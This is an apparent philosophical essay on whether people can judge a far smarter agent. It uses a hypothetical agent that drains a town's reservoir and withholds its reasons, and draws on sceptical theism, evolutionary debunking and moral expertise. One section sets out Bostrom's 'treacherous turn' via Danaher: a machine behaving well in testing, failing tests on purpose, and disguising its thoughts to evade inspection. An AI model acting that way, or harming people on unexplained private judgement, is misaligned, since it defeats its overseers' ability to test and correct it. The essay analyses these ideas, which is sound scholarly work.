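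Other explanations of fairness rely on equality more directly. Torsell, in *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, models a population in which some individuals care only about their own gains and others also dislike unequal outcomes. Pairs repeatedly divide a good, each demanding a small, medium or large share, and neither gets anything if their demands add up to more than there is. The individuals who dislike inequality eventually take over. But in this model both players have the same options and lose equally if they fail to agree, and neither condition holds between the agent and the town.

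### Keeping the strongest in line

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm asked why people in small traditional societies live roughly as political equals when the African great apes have marked dominance hierarchies. In a 1993 article, excerpted in P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, he argued that followers band together to dominate their leaders and, in extreme cases, kill them. Some !Kung communities in southern Africa executed extremely aggressive men, and the Yaruro of South America killed a chief who had made his own deals with outsiders.

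Milder methods are often enough. Boehm retells what the anthropologist Jean Briggs saw while living with a small band of Utku in northern Canada. A forceful man called Inuttiaq led the band's church services and tried to make everyone stand at certain points. People obeyed at first, but more and more of them ignored him, and he stopped giving the order. Briggs read the band's mood less well. She was bad at hiding her temper, once threw a knife into a pile of fish, and eventually spent three months as an outcast.

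Boehm's account explains how a rule could come to bind even the strongest person. *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* argues that an alliance that could safely kill the most intimidating member of a group could kill any other member too, so everybody had a strong reason to follow its norms. *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* adds that larger brains may have made such alliances possible by helping people attract allies and remember past conflicts. Intelligence promoted equality because the followers had as much of it as the leader, whereas the agent by the reservoir could probably see an alliance forming before its members did.

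Boehm was writing mainly about equality among adult men. In *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025) present evidence that supposedly egalitarian societies are often unequal in seven respects, including gender, age and knowledge, leadership, property and reproduction. They think relative equality persists where most people can secure their own food, status and autonomy, even without a general love of fairness.

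This evidence weakens the claim that moral rules arose among people of equal power. A young wife and a respected elder were not equals, but their society had moral rules for both. The evidence does much less to weaken the claim about intelligence, because the wife and the elder spoke the same language and could follow most of each other's reasons. Nobody in these societies had to judge an adult whose reasoning no one else could follow.

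### Receivers who can't refuse

Experimental games separate fairness from power more clearly. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and a second player accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. A dictator game is the same except that the second player can't refuse.

University students offer much less in the dictator game than in the ultimatum game. *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports that their average offer in the ultimatum game is between 40% and 45% of the money, and the most common offer is half. Receivers turn down offers of 20% about half the time. In the dictator game, the average offer is usually between 20% and 30%, and the most common offer is nothing. Much of the students' generosity seems to depend on the receiver's power to retaliate, as Hume would have expected,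 but many students give something even to a stranger who has no such power.

Students are an unusual sample, so Henrich and his colleagues took the games to foragers, herders and small farmers in 15 small-scale societies. They found no society whose members played completely selfishly, and much more variation than among students. The way people played often resembled how they dealt with each other in everyday life. The more a society traded in markets, and the more its members gained from working together, the more generously or cooperatively they played.

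A second round included 2,148 people in 15 populations, from Hadza foragers in Tanzania to wage workers in Missouri. In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010) report average offers ranging across populations from 25% to 51% in the ultimatum game and from 26% to 47% in the dictator game. Removing the receiver's power to refuse therefore made much less difference overall than it does among students. Offers varied more between populations than between the two games. The share of its food that a population bought, instead of growing, hunting or fishing it, accounted for about half of the variation in average dictator offers. The researchers estimate that a person in a fully market-based society with a world religion would offer 23 percentage points more than a person in a subsistence society with a local religion.

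These are correlations, and fair-minded people may find it easier to trade. *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* also questions whether the games measure what researchers use them to measure. Still, the variation counts against the idea that people treat strangers fairly only because instincts from small bands misfire in large societies. If that were the only reason, people should treat strangers about equally fairly everywhere. Henrich and colleagues think that norms and institutions recalibrated those instincts over roughly the last ten thousand years.

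If they are right, people can adapt their moral rules to partners their ancestors never met. But people adapted through many exchanges in which both sides could see who had done well. The town has dealt with only one agent and still doesn't know what it was trying to do. The players in these games were also human adults who understood the same rules, so the experimenters varied a receiver's power but not the gap in intelligence.

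### When a good rule misfires

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Moral Heuristics* (2005) that people take rules that work in familiar cases, treat them as universal principles and apply them where they do damage. In one study he cites, people chose between two cars. In a serious crash, drivers of the first car had a 2% chance of dying. Drivers of the second had a 1% chance, plus a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed by the air bag. Most people chose the first car, even though it nearly doubled their risk of dying. Sunstein thinks they were applying a rule against betrayal. That rule is sensible for choosing a bodyguard but doesn't fit an air bag, which is incapable of betrayal.

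The townspeople could be making the same mistake. If the agent was only making a forecast in spring, they have no more reason to feel betrayed by the agent than by an air bag.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer also thinks that people rely on simple moral rules, but he rejects Sunstein's method of criticizing them, which compares a rule's results with those of a better decision. Gigerenzer replies that people usually can't calculate the best decision in an uncertain world, and that a simple rule that ignores most of the information can do better than an elaborate calculation. He thinks a rule is good or bad only relative to a particular environment.

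Gigerenzer illustrates this with the rule "don't break ranks", which makes soldiers reliable comrades. In 1942 the commander of a German police battalion ordered his men to massacre the Jews of a Polish village, and offered to excuse those who didn't feel up to it. Only about a dozen of some 500 stepped forward. Gigerenzer suggests that many of the others stayed where they were because of the same rule.

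Sunstein would tell the townspeople to check their first reaction by reflecting on it, while Gigerenzer would tell them to find out which rules work in their new surroundings. Both approaches require information the townspeople don't have. Reflection exposes the mistake about air bags because people know how air bags work. Finding out which rules work with far more intelligent agents would take long experience with such agents and the ability to tell when a rule had worked.

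### Care for the helpless

Infants are a problem both for Gauthier's theory and for the claim that moral rules suit only near-equals. In *Mothers and Others* (2009), the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argues that human children grow so slowly that mothers could not have raised them alone. Grandmothers, older children, fathers and others helped, and babies who were good at engaging these carers were more likely to survive. Hrdy thinks this is how humans became so attentive to one another's feelings and intentions.

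The philosopher Patricia Churchland puts care at the root of morality. In *Braintrust* (2011), she argues that mammals evolved to extend their concern for their own safety to their helpless young, partly through hormones such as oxytocin. Some species then extended it to mates, relatives and companions. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar account of morality's origins and proposes that designers draw on it when building superintelligent AI, so that the AI would protect people out of empathy as well as because of outside constraints.

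A mother and her newborn differ more in understanding than any two healthy adults do. If parental care is part of morality, some moral heuristics suit parties who are far from equal. But parental care is conditional. Selection could favour it without repayment because children carry their parents' genes, and Hrdy's earlier book *Mother Nature* (1999) describes many mothers who abandoned babies when they had too little support to raise them. The agent isn't related to the townspeople, so this history gives them no reason to expect its care.

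A moral response can extend beyond the setting in which it evolved without becoming a mistake. People protect animals, for example, and kinship can't explain why. In 1822 the British parliament made it an offence to treat cattle cruelly, and a British law of 2022 recognises octopuses and crabs as sentient. A puppy may set off feelings that evolved for babies, but hardly anyone has that reaction to a crab. People extended their concern to crabs largely because of evidence that crabs can feel pain. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell cite concern for animals as a problem for anyone who thinks evolution confined human morality to cooperation within groups. This concern is often weak when acting on it is expensive, and people still kill tens of billions of farm animals a year. But few of those who care about crabs would call their concern a misfiring instinct, although it goes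 far beyond anything selection favoured.

A defender of near-parity can accept all this and restrict the claim to justice and fairness. Hume made a similar distinction, as Queloz explains in *Ideas as Remedies to Inconveniences* (2021). He thought parents' affection was natural and justice was an invention. The evidence supports the restricted claim better than the general one, because care evolved across an extreme gap in ability, while fairness seems to have evolved among people who could leave to cooperate with others.

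Under the restricted claim, the townspeople can still judge much about the draining. When they judge that it is terrible for ten thousand people to go without water, they are judging harm to human beings, which people have always had to do. Judging the agent's excuse is unfamiliar. The examples of babies and animals don't help with this, because people care for them without having to assess reasons more sophisticated than their own.

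### Street's dilemma and Joyce's pill

So far the worry has been that moral judgement may fail outside the conditions it suits. A debunking argument goes further and challenges any belief whose cause had nothing to do with its truth. Some philosophers think this describes every moral belief we have.

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Street begins with the premise that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Creatures inclined to protect their young leave more descendants than those inclined to eat them. Charles Darwin remarked that if people had been raised in the conditions of hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Street asks moral realists how this influence relates to the moral truths they believe in.

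If natural selection shaped people's values without any relation to moral truth, only an extraordinary coincidence would have brought those values close to it. If there is a relation, the most likely one is that our ancestors survived better because they could detect moral truths, but Street argues that this is a poor scientific hypothesis. Parents who valued their children had more surviving children, which explains why people value children whether or not children matter. She concludes that realists should give up the idea that moral truths are independent of what people value.

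Richard Joyce draws a different conclusion in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). Suppose you learn that you believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo only because someone once gave you a pill that causes this belief. The belief is true, but now that you know about the pill, you should stop relying on it until you find independent evidence. Joyce thinks that natural selection gave people moral beliefs in much the same way, because the beliefs were useful, whether or not they were true. He infers that these beliefs lack justification, but not that they are false.

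Neither argument is specific to intelligence gaps. If Joyce is right, the townspeople have no more justification for condemning a neighbour who beats his children than for condemning the agent. The argument about far greater minds is more selective, because it requires moral judgement to be reliable about minds like ours and unreliable about minds far beyond them. Nobody can combine this argument with Joyce's, because anyone who thinks the town's judgements are less reliable about the agent than about the neighbour has to think they are fairly reliable about the neighbour, which Joyce denies.

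### Three replies to the debunkers

Enoch accepts that moral truth did not influence selection, but he denies that realists must therefore see the match between moral beliefs and moral truths as an extraordinary coincidence. He assumes that survival, or whatever else selection promotes, is at least somewhat good. Selection favoured moral beliefs that helped people survive. If survival is good, many of those beliefs will be true, such as the belief that parents should feed their children. The beliefs and the truths match because both are connected with survival.

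An obvious objection is that selection would have made people believe survival is good whether or not it is, so Enoch's assumption is one of the beliefs in dispute. A defender can answer that we trust our eyesight even though nobody can show it to be reliable without using it. That seems a fair answer to a general doubt about morality, but it helps little with the agent. Our ancestors' beliefs about how to treat neighbours affected whether they survived, but their beliefs about far greater minds did not. So even on Enoch's account, nothing kept their beliefs about such minds in line with the truth.

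Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, in *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012), defend Sidgwick's principle that one individual's good matters no more than another's. It is hard to see how natural selection could have favoured belief in this principle, since selection should favour people who put themselves, their relatives and their allies first. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think people discovered it by reasoning. The ability to reason evolved because it solved practical problems, but those who have it can follow an argument to conclusions that do nothing for their survival.

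Guy Kahane objects in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014) that an impartial principle has no consequences until we know what is good for individuals. The beliefs that pain is bad and pleasure good are among the easiest to explain by natural selection. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can answer that people know pain is bad because they feel it, and don't need to infer it from anything. If this answer works, their reply applies more widely than Enoch's, since Sidgwick's principle covers any being whose life can go well or badly. Anyone the agent saved by draining the reservoir would then count as much as the townspeople do. The townspeople would still have to find out whether draining it saved anyone, and what counts as a good life for beings they may know nothing about.

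Mathematics is the best example of a way of thinking that has gone beyond its evolved origin. People share with many animals a rough sense of number, useful for comparing heaps of fruit, and mathematicians built on it to prove theorems about infinite collections. Justin Clarke-Doane argues in *Morality and Mathematics* (2012) that evolutionary debunking threatens realism about mathematics about as much as it threatens realism about morality. Anyone confident that there are truths of arithmetic can take this as a reason to doubt the debunking argument.

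The comparison is less encouraging about how people would extend moral judgement to the agent. Mathematicians go beyond their sense of number with proofs, which others can check line by line, and they nearly always come to agree. Moral philosophers have no procedure as good. They have argued about Sidgwick's principle for well over a century, and many still reject it.

### Unreliable or undefined

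If evolution equipped people to judge only near-equals, their judgement of the agent may be as unreliable as a lorry's weight read from bathroom scales. The lorry still has a weight, which a weighbridge can measure. Similarly, the draining could be definitely wrong or definitely permissible even if the town was badly placed to tell which.

Even when debunking arguments succeed, they only take away the justification for a belief. In Joyce's example, learning that a pill made you believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo removes your justification for that belief, but it doesn't change whether he lost or what "Napoleon lost" means. Street also concludes that moral truth depends on what people value, but on her view the town's verdict is still meaningful. The townspeople can work out from their own values whether the agent's act was bad, however intelligent the agent is.

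To show that "wrong" is undefined across the gap, someone would need an argument about the meaning of the word. It might resemble the argument in mathematics about whether there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. There seem to be fewer even numbers, because the whole numbers include all of them and the odd numbers too. But each whole number can also be paired with its double, with nothing left over on either side, so there seem to be equally many. These two tests always agree for finite collections, so nobody had to decide which of them "as many" meant. For infinite collections they disagree. In the nineteenth century, Georg Cantor chose pairing as the test and built a successful theory on it.

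"Wrong" might have several tests too. Among people, an act that breaks a promise and does serious harm is usually also one that the agent can't justify to those harmed and can be called to account for. In the reservoir case, these features don't all occur together. The agent did serious harm and, in the town's view, broke a promise, but it may have an excellent justification that nobody in the town could follow, and nobody can call it to account. If people's use of "wrong" has never settled which of these features matters most, the question of whether the draining was wrong may have no answer until they settle it. That would be because of how they use the word, and it would still be true if their moral judgement had some origin other than evolution.

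## Can we judge an agent whose reasons we cannot follow?

Even if "wrong" applies to the draining, the verdict depends on a reason nobody in the town can follow. The townspeople have spent all winter looking for a reason that would justify leaving ten thousand people without water, and they have found none. Whether this counts against the agent depends on how likely they were to find a good reason if the agent had one. Philosophers of religion have argued about the same problem since the 1970s, because a believer has to explain why God permits suffering that seems to serve no purpose.

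### Rowe's fawn and Wykstra's infant

In 1979 the American philosopher William Rowe described a fawn that is burned in a forest fire and lies in agony for several days before it dies. An all-powerful, all-knowing being could have prevented this. Rowe argued that a wholly good being would have done so, unless the suffering was necessary for some greater good or for avoiding something at least as bad. He could think of no such good. The fawn hadn't misused its free will, and its agony didn't improve anyone's character. He later added the real case of a five-year-old girl in Michigan whom her mother's boyfriend raped and murdered. Rowe concluded that probably nothing could justify God in permitting these deaths, and that such a God therefore probably doesn't exist. *Rowe's Arguments from Evil* notes that he admitted the fawn's suffering might serve goods nobody has dreamed of. But he thought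 it absurd that all the suffering in the world was necessary in this way.

Stephen Wykstra replied in 1984 that Rowe couldn't simply infer "there is no reason" from "we see no reason". On his principle, failing to see something is a reason to think it absent only if you would probably have seen it had it been there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* illustrates this with a doctor who drops a needle on the floor, looks it over and announces that it is free of germs. The needle would have looked the same with germs on it, so the doctor has learned nothing about germs by looking.

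Wykstra compared people looking for God's reasons to a one-month-old baby trying to work out why its parents let it suffer. The baby would miss most of its parents' reasons however good they were, and Wykstra thought people should expect to miss most of God's. This position, called sceptical theism, holds that our failure to see a reason for God to permit an evil is not evidence that no such reason exists. An atheist can accept it, because it concerns only what people could expect to see if God existed.

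The townspeople are better placed to judge than the baby, because they know what a reservoir is for and can find out where the water went. Rowe likewise objected that adults are not much like infants, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evidential Problem of Evil*, the sceptical theist William Alston conceded that the comparison had weaknesses. Alston preferred to compare people with a first-year physics student who can't see why a quantum theorist drew her conclusions, or with someone who has never left his forest and infers that there is nothing beyond it.

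The student and the forest dweller can at least guess what sort of thing they are missing. Similarly, a beginner at chess knows that the grandmaster wants to win but not how a particular move helps. The agent might have drained the reservoir to save lives, through a chain of causes too long for anyone in the town to follow. Or it might have acted for a good that no human has ever heard of.

In his version of sceptical theism, Michael Bergmann says we have no good reason to think that the goods and evils we know of, or the connections we know of between them, are representative of all there are. Similarly, a gardener who has grown only habaneros can't say when every kind of hot pepper flowers. Our sample may still be representative, but Bergmann thinks we can't tell whether it is.

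### The reservoir in numbers

Probability theory makes Wykstra's principle more precise. Let p be the probability, before anyone looks for a reason, that the agent had a good one. Let m be the chance that the townspeople would miss a good reason if there were one, and assume that they never imagine a good reason where there is none. Once they have looked and seen nothing, the probability that there is no good reason is

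(1 − p) / (1 − p + pm).

If the townspeople start at even odds (p = 0.5) and would miss a good reason 20% of the time, seeing none raises the probability that there is none from 50% to about 83%. They might be in roughly this position when a neighbour does something strange. If they would miss a good reason 95% of the time, the probability rises only to about 51%, so they have learned almost nothing from a winter of hard thought.

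Now suppose that only 5% of agents like this one have good reasons when they do such things. If the town would still miss a good reason 95% of the time, then after it looks and finds none, the probability that there is none is about 95%, almost exactly what it was before. If 95% of such agents had good reasons, that probability would be about 5%. When the gap is large, the verdict depends almost entirely on what the townspeople already know about the agent rather than on their puzzlement over the act. A believer who is confident on other grounds that God is good can remain confident after hearing about the fawn, but the town has no comparable grounds for trusting its neighbour.

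Wykstra and Perrine defend the principle in *Foundations of skeptical theism* against Justin McBrayer, who objected that inductive evidence often fails its test. Suppose a nursery reports that a child has slept at nap time every day for three months. The report is a good reason to think she is asleep today, yet it would be the same if she were awake. Their solution, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to state the principle in terms of probability. Evidence can move someone from doubt to belief only if that evidence would be less than 50% likely if the belief were false. The town's failure to see a reason meets this condition when m is 20% but not when m is 95%.

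Starting from even odds may assume more knowledge than the town has. Rowe also used a starting probability of 0.5 in one of his arguments, and *Rowe's Arguments from Evil* objects that choosing this figure means holding a definite opinion that the evidence on the two sides is equal. If the townspeople have no opinion about how often such agents act for good reasons, they can't choose a value for p, and when m is high, their failure to see a reason doesn't give them an opinion either. In Bergmann's version, m is uncertain too. If m could be anything, then starting from even odds, the probability that the agent has no good reason could be anywhere between 50% and 100%. The town therefore can't tell how much its failure to see a reason counts against the agent, though it never counts in the agent's favour.

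One unexplained act may reveal little, but the agent will presumably act again. If it either always has good reasons or never does, and the town has an independent 5% chance of spotting a good reason each time there is one, then twenty acts with no reason in sight raise the probability that it never has one from 50% to about 74%. Perrine and Wykstra reject the theological version of this argument. They point out that a sunrise is evidence against the theory that the earth circles the sun while always keeping the same side towards it, but further sunrises do nothing to refute the theory that the earth circles the sun and also spins. Similarly, a few unexplained acts might show that the agent's reasons are not the kind people can see, and further unexplained acts would then be no more evidence that it has none.

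The town may learn more by comparing explanations of everything the agent does. Paul Draper, developing an idea of Hume's, argued that pleasure and pain mostly follow their biological role, rewarding what helps animals survive and deterring what doesn't. We would expect this in an indifferent universe, but under a good God we might expect pleasure and pain to have moral purposes as well. Similarly, if the agent's unexplained acts nearly always leave it with more water, the simplest explanation is that it wants water. Sceptical theists reply that nobody can predict what a good being with hidden reasons would do. But if the hypothesis that the agent is good fits any conduct, its defenders can't cite anything it has done as evidence of its goodness.

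### The child tied to a tree

The main objection to sceptical theism is that it would stop people from helping one another. John Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, illustrates it with a walker who finds a small child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. Almost everyone thinks the walker should untie the child and call an ambulance. But if the walker believes that terrible suffering may be necessary for a greater good, then rescuing the child might prevent that good. Scott Sehon, whom Danaher quotes, concludes that such a believer should suffer "moral paralysis" and also be unwilling to judge what other people do.

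Some sceptical theists reply that God has commanded people to help. This reply depends on trusting God's word, and Erik Wielenberg has argued that a God with hidden reasons for permitting suffering might also have hidden reasons for lying. Anyone in the town who wants to excuse the agent faces the same problem. If the agent could have had a good but hidden reason for draining the reservoir, it could also have had one for falsely claiming that it had a reason to drain it.

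Another reply is that God may permit a harm because the permission itself is valuable. A parent might let a child neglect her homework to give her the chance to become responsible, even though the parent doesn't want her to get a bad mark. Similarly, a believer can say that God wants people to help the child in the woods and leaves them free to do it. This reply can't excuse the agent, which drained the reservoir itself.

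A more promising reply distinguishes what God ought to do from what people ought to do. The goods we know of may be a poor guide to God's obligations but an adequate guide to our own. The philosopher Daniel Howard-Snyder adds that if our obligations depend on facts we usually can't know, such as all the future consequences of our acts, then everyone should be unsure what they ought to do, whether or not they accept sceptical theism. If our obligations depend on facts we usually can know, sceptical theism gives us no reason to doubt what we ought to do.

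This seems right about the walker, and about the townspeople when they truck in water for each other. They can see that people are thirsty, and they have no reason to think that relieving thirst does hidden harm rather than hidden good. The argument is harder to apply when helping means undoing what the agent did. Suppose the townspeople could break its pumps and refill the reservoir. An omnipotent God could stop any rescue that would ruin a greater plan, but the agent may not be able to stop the townspeople. If it had a good reason, they might ruin something important. How seriously they should take that risk depends again on p. If few agents like this one have good reasons, they should refill the reservoir.

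### Danaher on machines that behave well

Danaher's main subject is an argument in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Some critics of Bostrom's warnings about advanced AI proposed keeping a new machine in a closed test environment and releasing it only after it had behaved well many times. Bostrom answered that a machine with harmful goals would also behave well, because it would realise that good behaviour would get it released. It might also fail difficult tests on purpose to seem less capable. It would reveal its goals only when nobody could stop it, a change he called the "treacherous turn".

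Danaher argues that Bostrom and the sceptical theists reason in the same way. Sceptical theists say we can't conclude that an evil is pointless just because it seems pointless, and Bostrom says we can't conclude that a machine is harmless just because it seems harmless. In both cases the inference fails because a mind far greater than ours may have long-term plans that we can't detect.

Danaher draws two opposite conclusions from this comparison and doesn't choose between them. The first is that Bostrom's argument leads to absurdity. People rely all the time on the past behaviour of their machines, and rejecting such evidence only for AI repeats Hume's doubt about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. People are right to ignore Hume's doubt in everyday life, and perhaps they should ignore Bostrom's too. The second conclusion is that Bostrom is right but not worried enough. If good behaviour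 proves so little, AI's apparent benefits may not be real benefits in the long run, and people should shut down AI research and hope that no existing machine is already deceiving them.

In the paper, Danaher suggested that IBM's Watson, which had won a television quiz, might already be hiding its intelligence. Kaj Sotala objected that people knew a lot about how such systems worked and could be fairly confident that none had reached that point. In a summary for the IEET, a technology think tank, Danaher accepted this criticism but still doubted that anyone would know what to look for when a machine first saw the advantage of deceiving people.

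The formula for the reservoir also works here, with the conclusion reversed. If we start at even odds that a machine is safe, and assume that a safe machine always passes the test, the value of a pass depends on how often a dangerous machine would pass too. If it would pass 95% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the machine is safe to only about 51%. If it would pass 20% of the time, a pass raises the probability to 83%. This weakens the comparison with Hume, because his doubt applies to any evidence from the past, while Bostrom doubts this evidence because he thinks it would look the same whether the machine was safe or dangerous. His reason doesn't apply to a test that a dangerous machine would probably fail, which might be an examination of its internal workings. Bostrom thinks that a clever enough machine would expect such an examination and disguise its thoughts. If he is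 right about every test that people could devise, Danaher's more alarming conclusion follows.

The town has a similar problem with the agent's record. Twenty kept promises would be good evidence for a higher estimate of p only if an agent that wanted the reservoir would probably have broken some of them. Such an agent might have kept them all because it needed time to build its pumps. Anyone choosing which moral adviser to trust faces the same difficulty.

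### Are any reasons beyond human understanding?

These arguments matter most if even people who try very hard are likely to miss a good reason. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch claims that human beings can understand anything that anyone can understand, so no reason could be permanently out of reach. He draws on the theory of computation, which holds that a universal computer can carry out any computation that another computer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks the same is true of minds that can create explanations, as human minds can. In his view, a greater mind could be faster and hold more at once, but people can make up for both with machines and patience. He thinks belief in a world we could never understand is no better than belief in the supernatural.

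Colin McGinn takes the opposite view. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to something if it can never form the concepts needed to understand that thing. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and people can grasp things that monkeys can't. Human brains evolved too, so McGinn sees no reason to expect them to grasp everything, and he suspects that our minds are closed to the explanation of consciousness.

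Deutsch's argument from computers doesn't show that we could understand the agent's reasons. A clerk with enough paper and time could carry out every step of a program by hand without knowing what it was for. If the program reproduced the agent's thinking about the reservoir, the clerk would reach the agent's conclusion without understanding it. Deutsch can reply that understanding is itself a computation, which a brain with enough extra memory could perform. But the resulting person might be so different from the clerk that it would be odd to say the clerk now understood, much as Conitzer's ant that grasped relativity would hardly be an ant.

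McGinn's comparison with animals has the same weakness as Vinge's example of the dog, because people can build on one another's explanations. They have acquired concepts, such as curved space, that must once have seemed impossible to grasp. Nobody has produced an example of a concept that people can't grasp, but by Wykstra's principle this is weak evidence that none exist, because nobody could explain such a concept to us.

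This dispute makes little difference to the town's immediate problem, because an explanation that takes three hundred years to learn is no more use this winter than one that nobody could ever learn. In both cases m is high. The dispute does affect how much weight the townspeople should give the agent's claim that it cannot explain. If Deutsch is right, the claim is false unless it only means that an explanation would take too long. Even if McGinn is right, the agent could probably explain part of its reason. A vet can't explain immunity to a four-year-old, but she can say that the injection will stop the puppy from getting ill. The agent could at least say whom the draining helped and what would have happened otherwise, unless those facts also depend on concepts that people lack.

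### Does the agent owe the town a justification?

Rowe thought that God would owe people something of this kind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted that an amateur can't expect to know the reasons for all of Garry Kasparov's moves. But Kasparov has a good reason to keep his plans from his opponent, while God would have a strong reason to help people understand their suffering, because understanding it would make it easier to bear. If God couldn't explain, Rowe thought, God would at least comfort them, as loving parents stay with a child during painful treatment. Bergmann replies that God's silence might serve some good we don't know about. The agent's defenders could say the same about its silence, but they would then be relying on a second unknown reason to justify keeping the first one hidden.

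T. M. Scanlon based a theory of right and wrong on justification to other people. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject, given that everyone is looking for principles they can all accept. This might seem to condemn the draining at once, because nobody in the town can follow the justification for it, so nobody there can accept it.

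Scanlon's test is less strict than that. It requires that an act be justifiable to those it affects, but they don't always have to receive and understand the justification. A surgeon can't explain an operation to an unconscious patient first, and parents can't explain an injection to a baby. Scanlon suggests that a trustee could raise objections on behalf of beings who can't assess principles for themselves. So on his view, even if the agent can't explain its act to the townspeople, it acted permissibly if they, or someone representing them, would have no reasonable objection once they knew all the facts.

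But the theory limits what the hidden reason could be. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped under equipment in a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint as serious as his. If the agent drained the reservoir to give a trillion beings a moment of slight pleasure each, a townsperson who went thirsty all winter could reasonably object, however large the total pleasure. Philosophers of religion disagree about a stricter limit. *Rowe's Arguments from Evil* holds that only goods for the murdered girl herself could justify God in permitting her suffering, while Alston and others may deny this. On Scanlon's theory, the townspeople need not benefit from the draining, but the agent's reason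 must be strong enough to answer each person's complaint.

A stronger argument for a duty to explain is that the townspeople could reasonably reject a principle that lets powerful agents do serious harm, without explanation, whenever they privately judge that they have a good reason. Such a principle would leave the town with no protection against an agent that was lying or mistaken. The townspeople could propose instead that any agent that does such harm must give warning, explain as much as the victims can follow, and make good whatever losses it can. Someone whose life depended on an immediate, secret act could reasonably object to a rule without exceptions, so the rule would have to allow for emergencies. Outside emergencies, an agent that broke the rule would wrong the town even if the draining itself was justified. No one can owe an explanation that is impossible to give, but the agent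 could have told people in September to fill their tanks without explaining why.

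## Can better moral judgement be recognised by those who lack it?

A beginner at chess can tell that a grandmaster is stronger without understanding any of her plans. If they play ten games and she wins all ten, the beginner only has to recognise checkmate and count the wins. Chess organisations convert such results into Elo ratings, and a player rated 400 points higher than her opponent should score about ten times as much. The best chess programs now beat every human, and people who can't explain a program's moves can still look up its results.

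There is no agreed way to score moral judgement. Suppose the agent that drained the reservoir now offers to settle the town's disputes, claiming that its moral judgement is better than the townspeople's. This is a larger claim than having a hidden reason for one act, because accepting it would mean trusting the agent about everything. Voting on how good its verdicts sound could mislead the townspeople. If beginners voted on chess moves, they would probably favour captures and mark a grandmaster down for giving away her queen, even when the sacrifice won the game.

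### How a novice chooses an expert

People who know no medicine still have to choose a doctor. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can compare how they argue, find out which one other experts agree with, look at their qualifications, ask whether either has something to gain, and check how often each has been right.

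Goldman thought the past record might be the best of these. A novice can often check it without the expert's knowledge, because many claims become easy to check later. Someone who knows no astronomy can't work out whether there will be an eclipse on a certain day forty years from now, but he can see for himself when the day comes. If an astronomer's predictions keep coming true, he has some reason to trust her about things he will never be able to check.

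Most of this evidence is missing in the reservoir case. The agent has no rivals of its own kind, and nobody is qualified to certify it. The townspeople do know that it gained their water, which is a reason to suspect bias. Its moral verdicts may never become easy to check, because no later event will show whether the draining was wrong. The nearest equivalent is hindsight, as when a man ignores a friend who urges him to own up to a fraud, then agrees ten years later that the friend was right. His change of mind is some evidence of the friend's good judgement. But people also change their minds for bad reasons, and an agent that could change them deliberately could make people agree with it later.

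Michael Cholbi calls this difficulty the credentials problem. In *Moral Expertise and the Credentials Problem* (2007), he argues that even if moral experts exist, the people who need them can't identify them. Only non-experts need a moral expert's advice, but they don't know enough to tell whether the advice is correct, so they can't tell whether the person giving it is an expert.

People who design moral machines face the same problem. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program meant to advise doctors. A medical ethicist trained it on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. For each possible response, she rated how strongly four moral duties applied, then said which response was right. The program looked for a rule that would reproduce her judgements. It couldn't learn from two trainers who disagreed, so somebody first had to decide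 which ethicist to trust.

Sarah McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) traces the problem to the lack of an independent check. People can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather they observe for themselves, but they can check someone's moral judgements only against other moral judgements. If the agent disagrees with the town, the townspeople have no neutral way to find out which side is more reliable.

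People can still test an adviser against the moral claims they are surest of. If it sees nothing wrong with torturing children for fun, nobody should trust its opinion on harder questions, such as water rights. This test is better at rejecting bad advisers than at finding good ones, because an adviser can agree with people about every easy case and still be wrong about the hard ones. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that language models agreed with people about dilemmas on which people largely agreed with each other. On dilemmas that divided people, the models tended towards the majority view and relied on a narrower set of values than people did. Testing the models only on the easy cases would not have revealed this difference. The test could also reject an adviser with better judgement than any human, if one of the claims people are surest of is mistaken.

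### Accepting a verdict and understanding it

Even if the townspeople somehow learned that the agent was the better judge, they would still not understand why its judgements were right. Alison Hills illustrates this gap in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) with the example of Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a friend she has good reason to trust, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. If the friend is right, Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. Someone who understood could explain the reason in her own words and apply it to a similar case, such as eating oysters, but Eleanor would have to ask her friend again.

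Hills thinks people usually have strong reasons to seek moral understanding instead of deferring to others, partly because they need it to do the right thing for the right reasons. Such understanding seems less important when other people would suffer from the delay. A plantation owner who freed the people he had enslaved because a trusted friend told him slavery was wrong did better than one who kept them enslaved until he understood it for himself.

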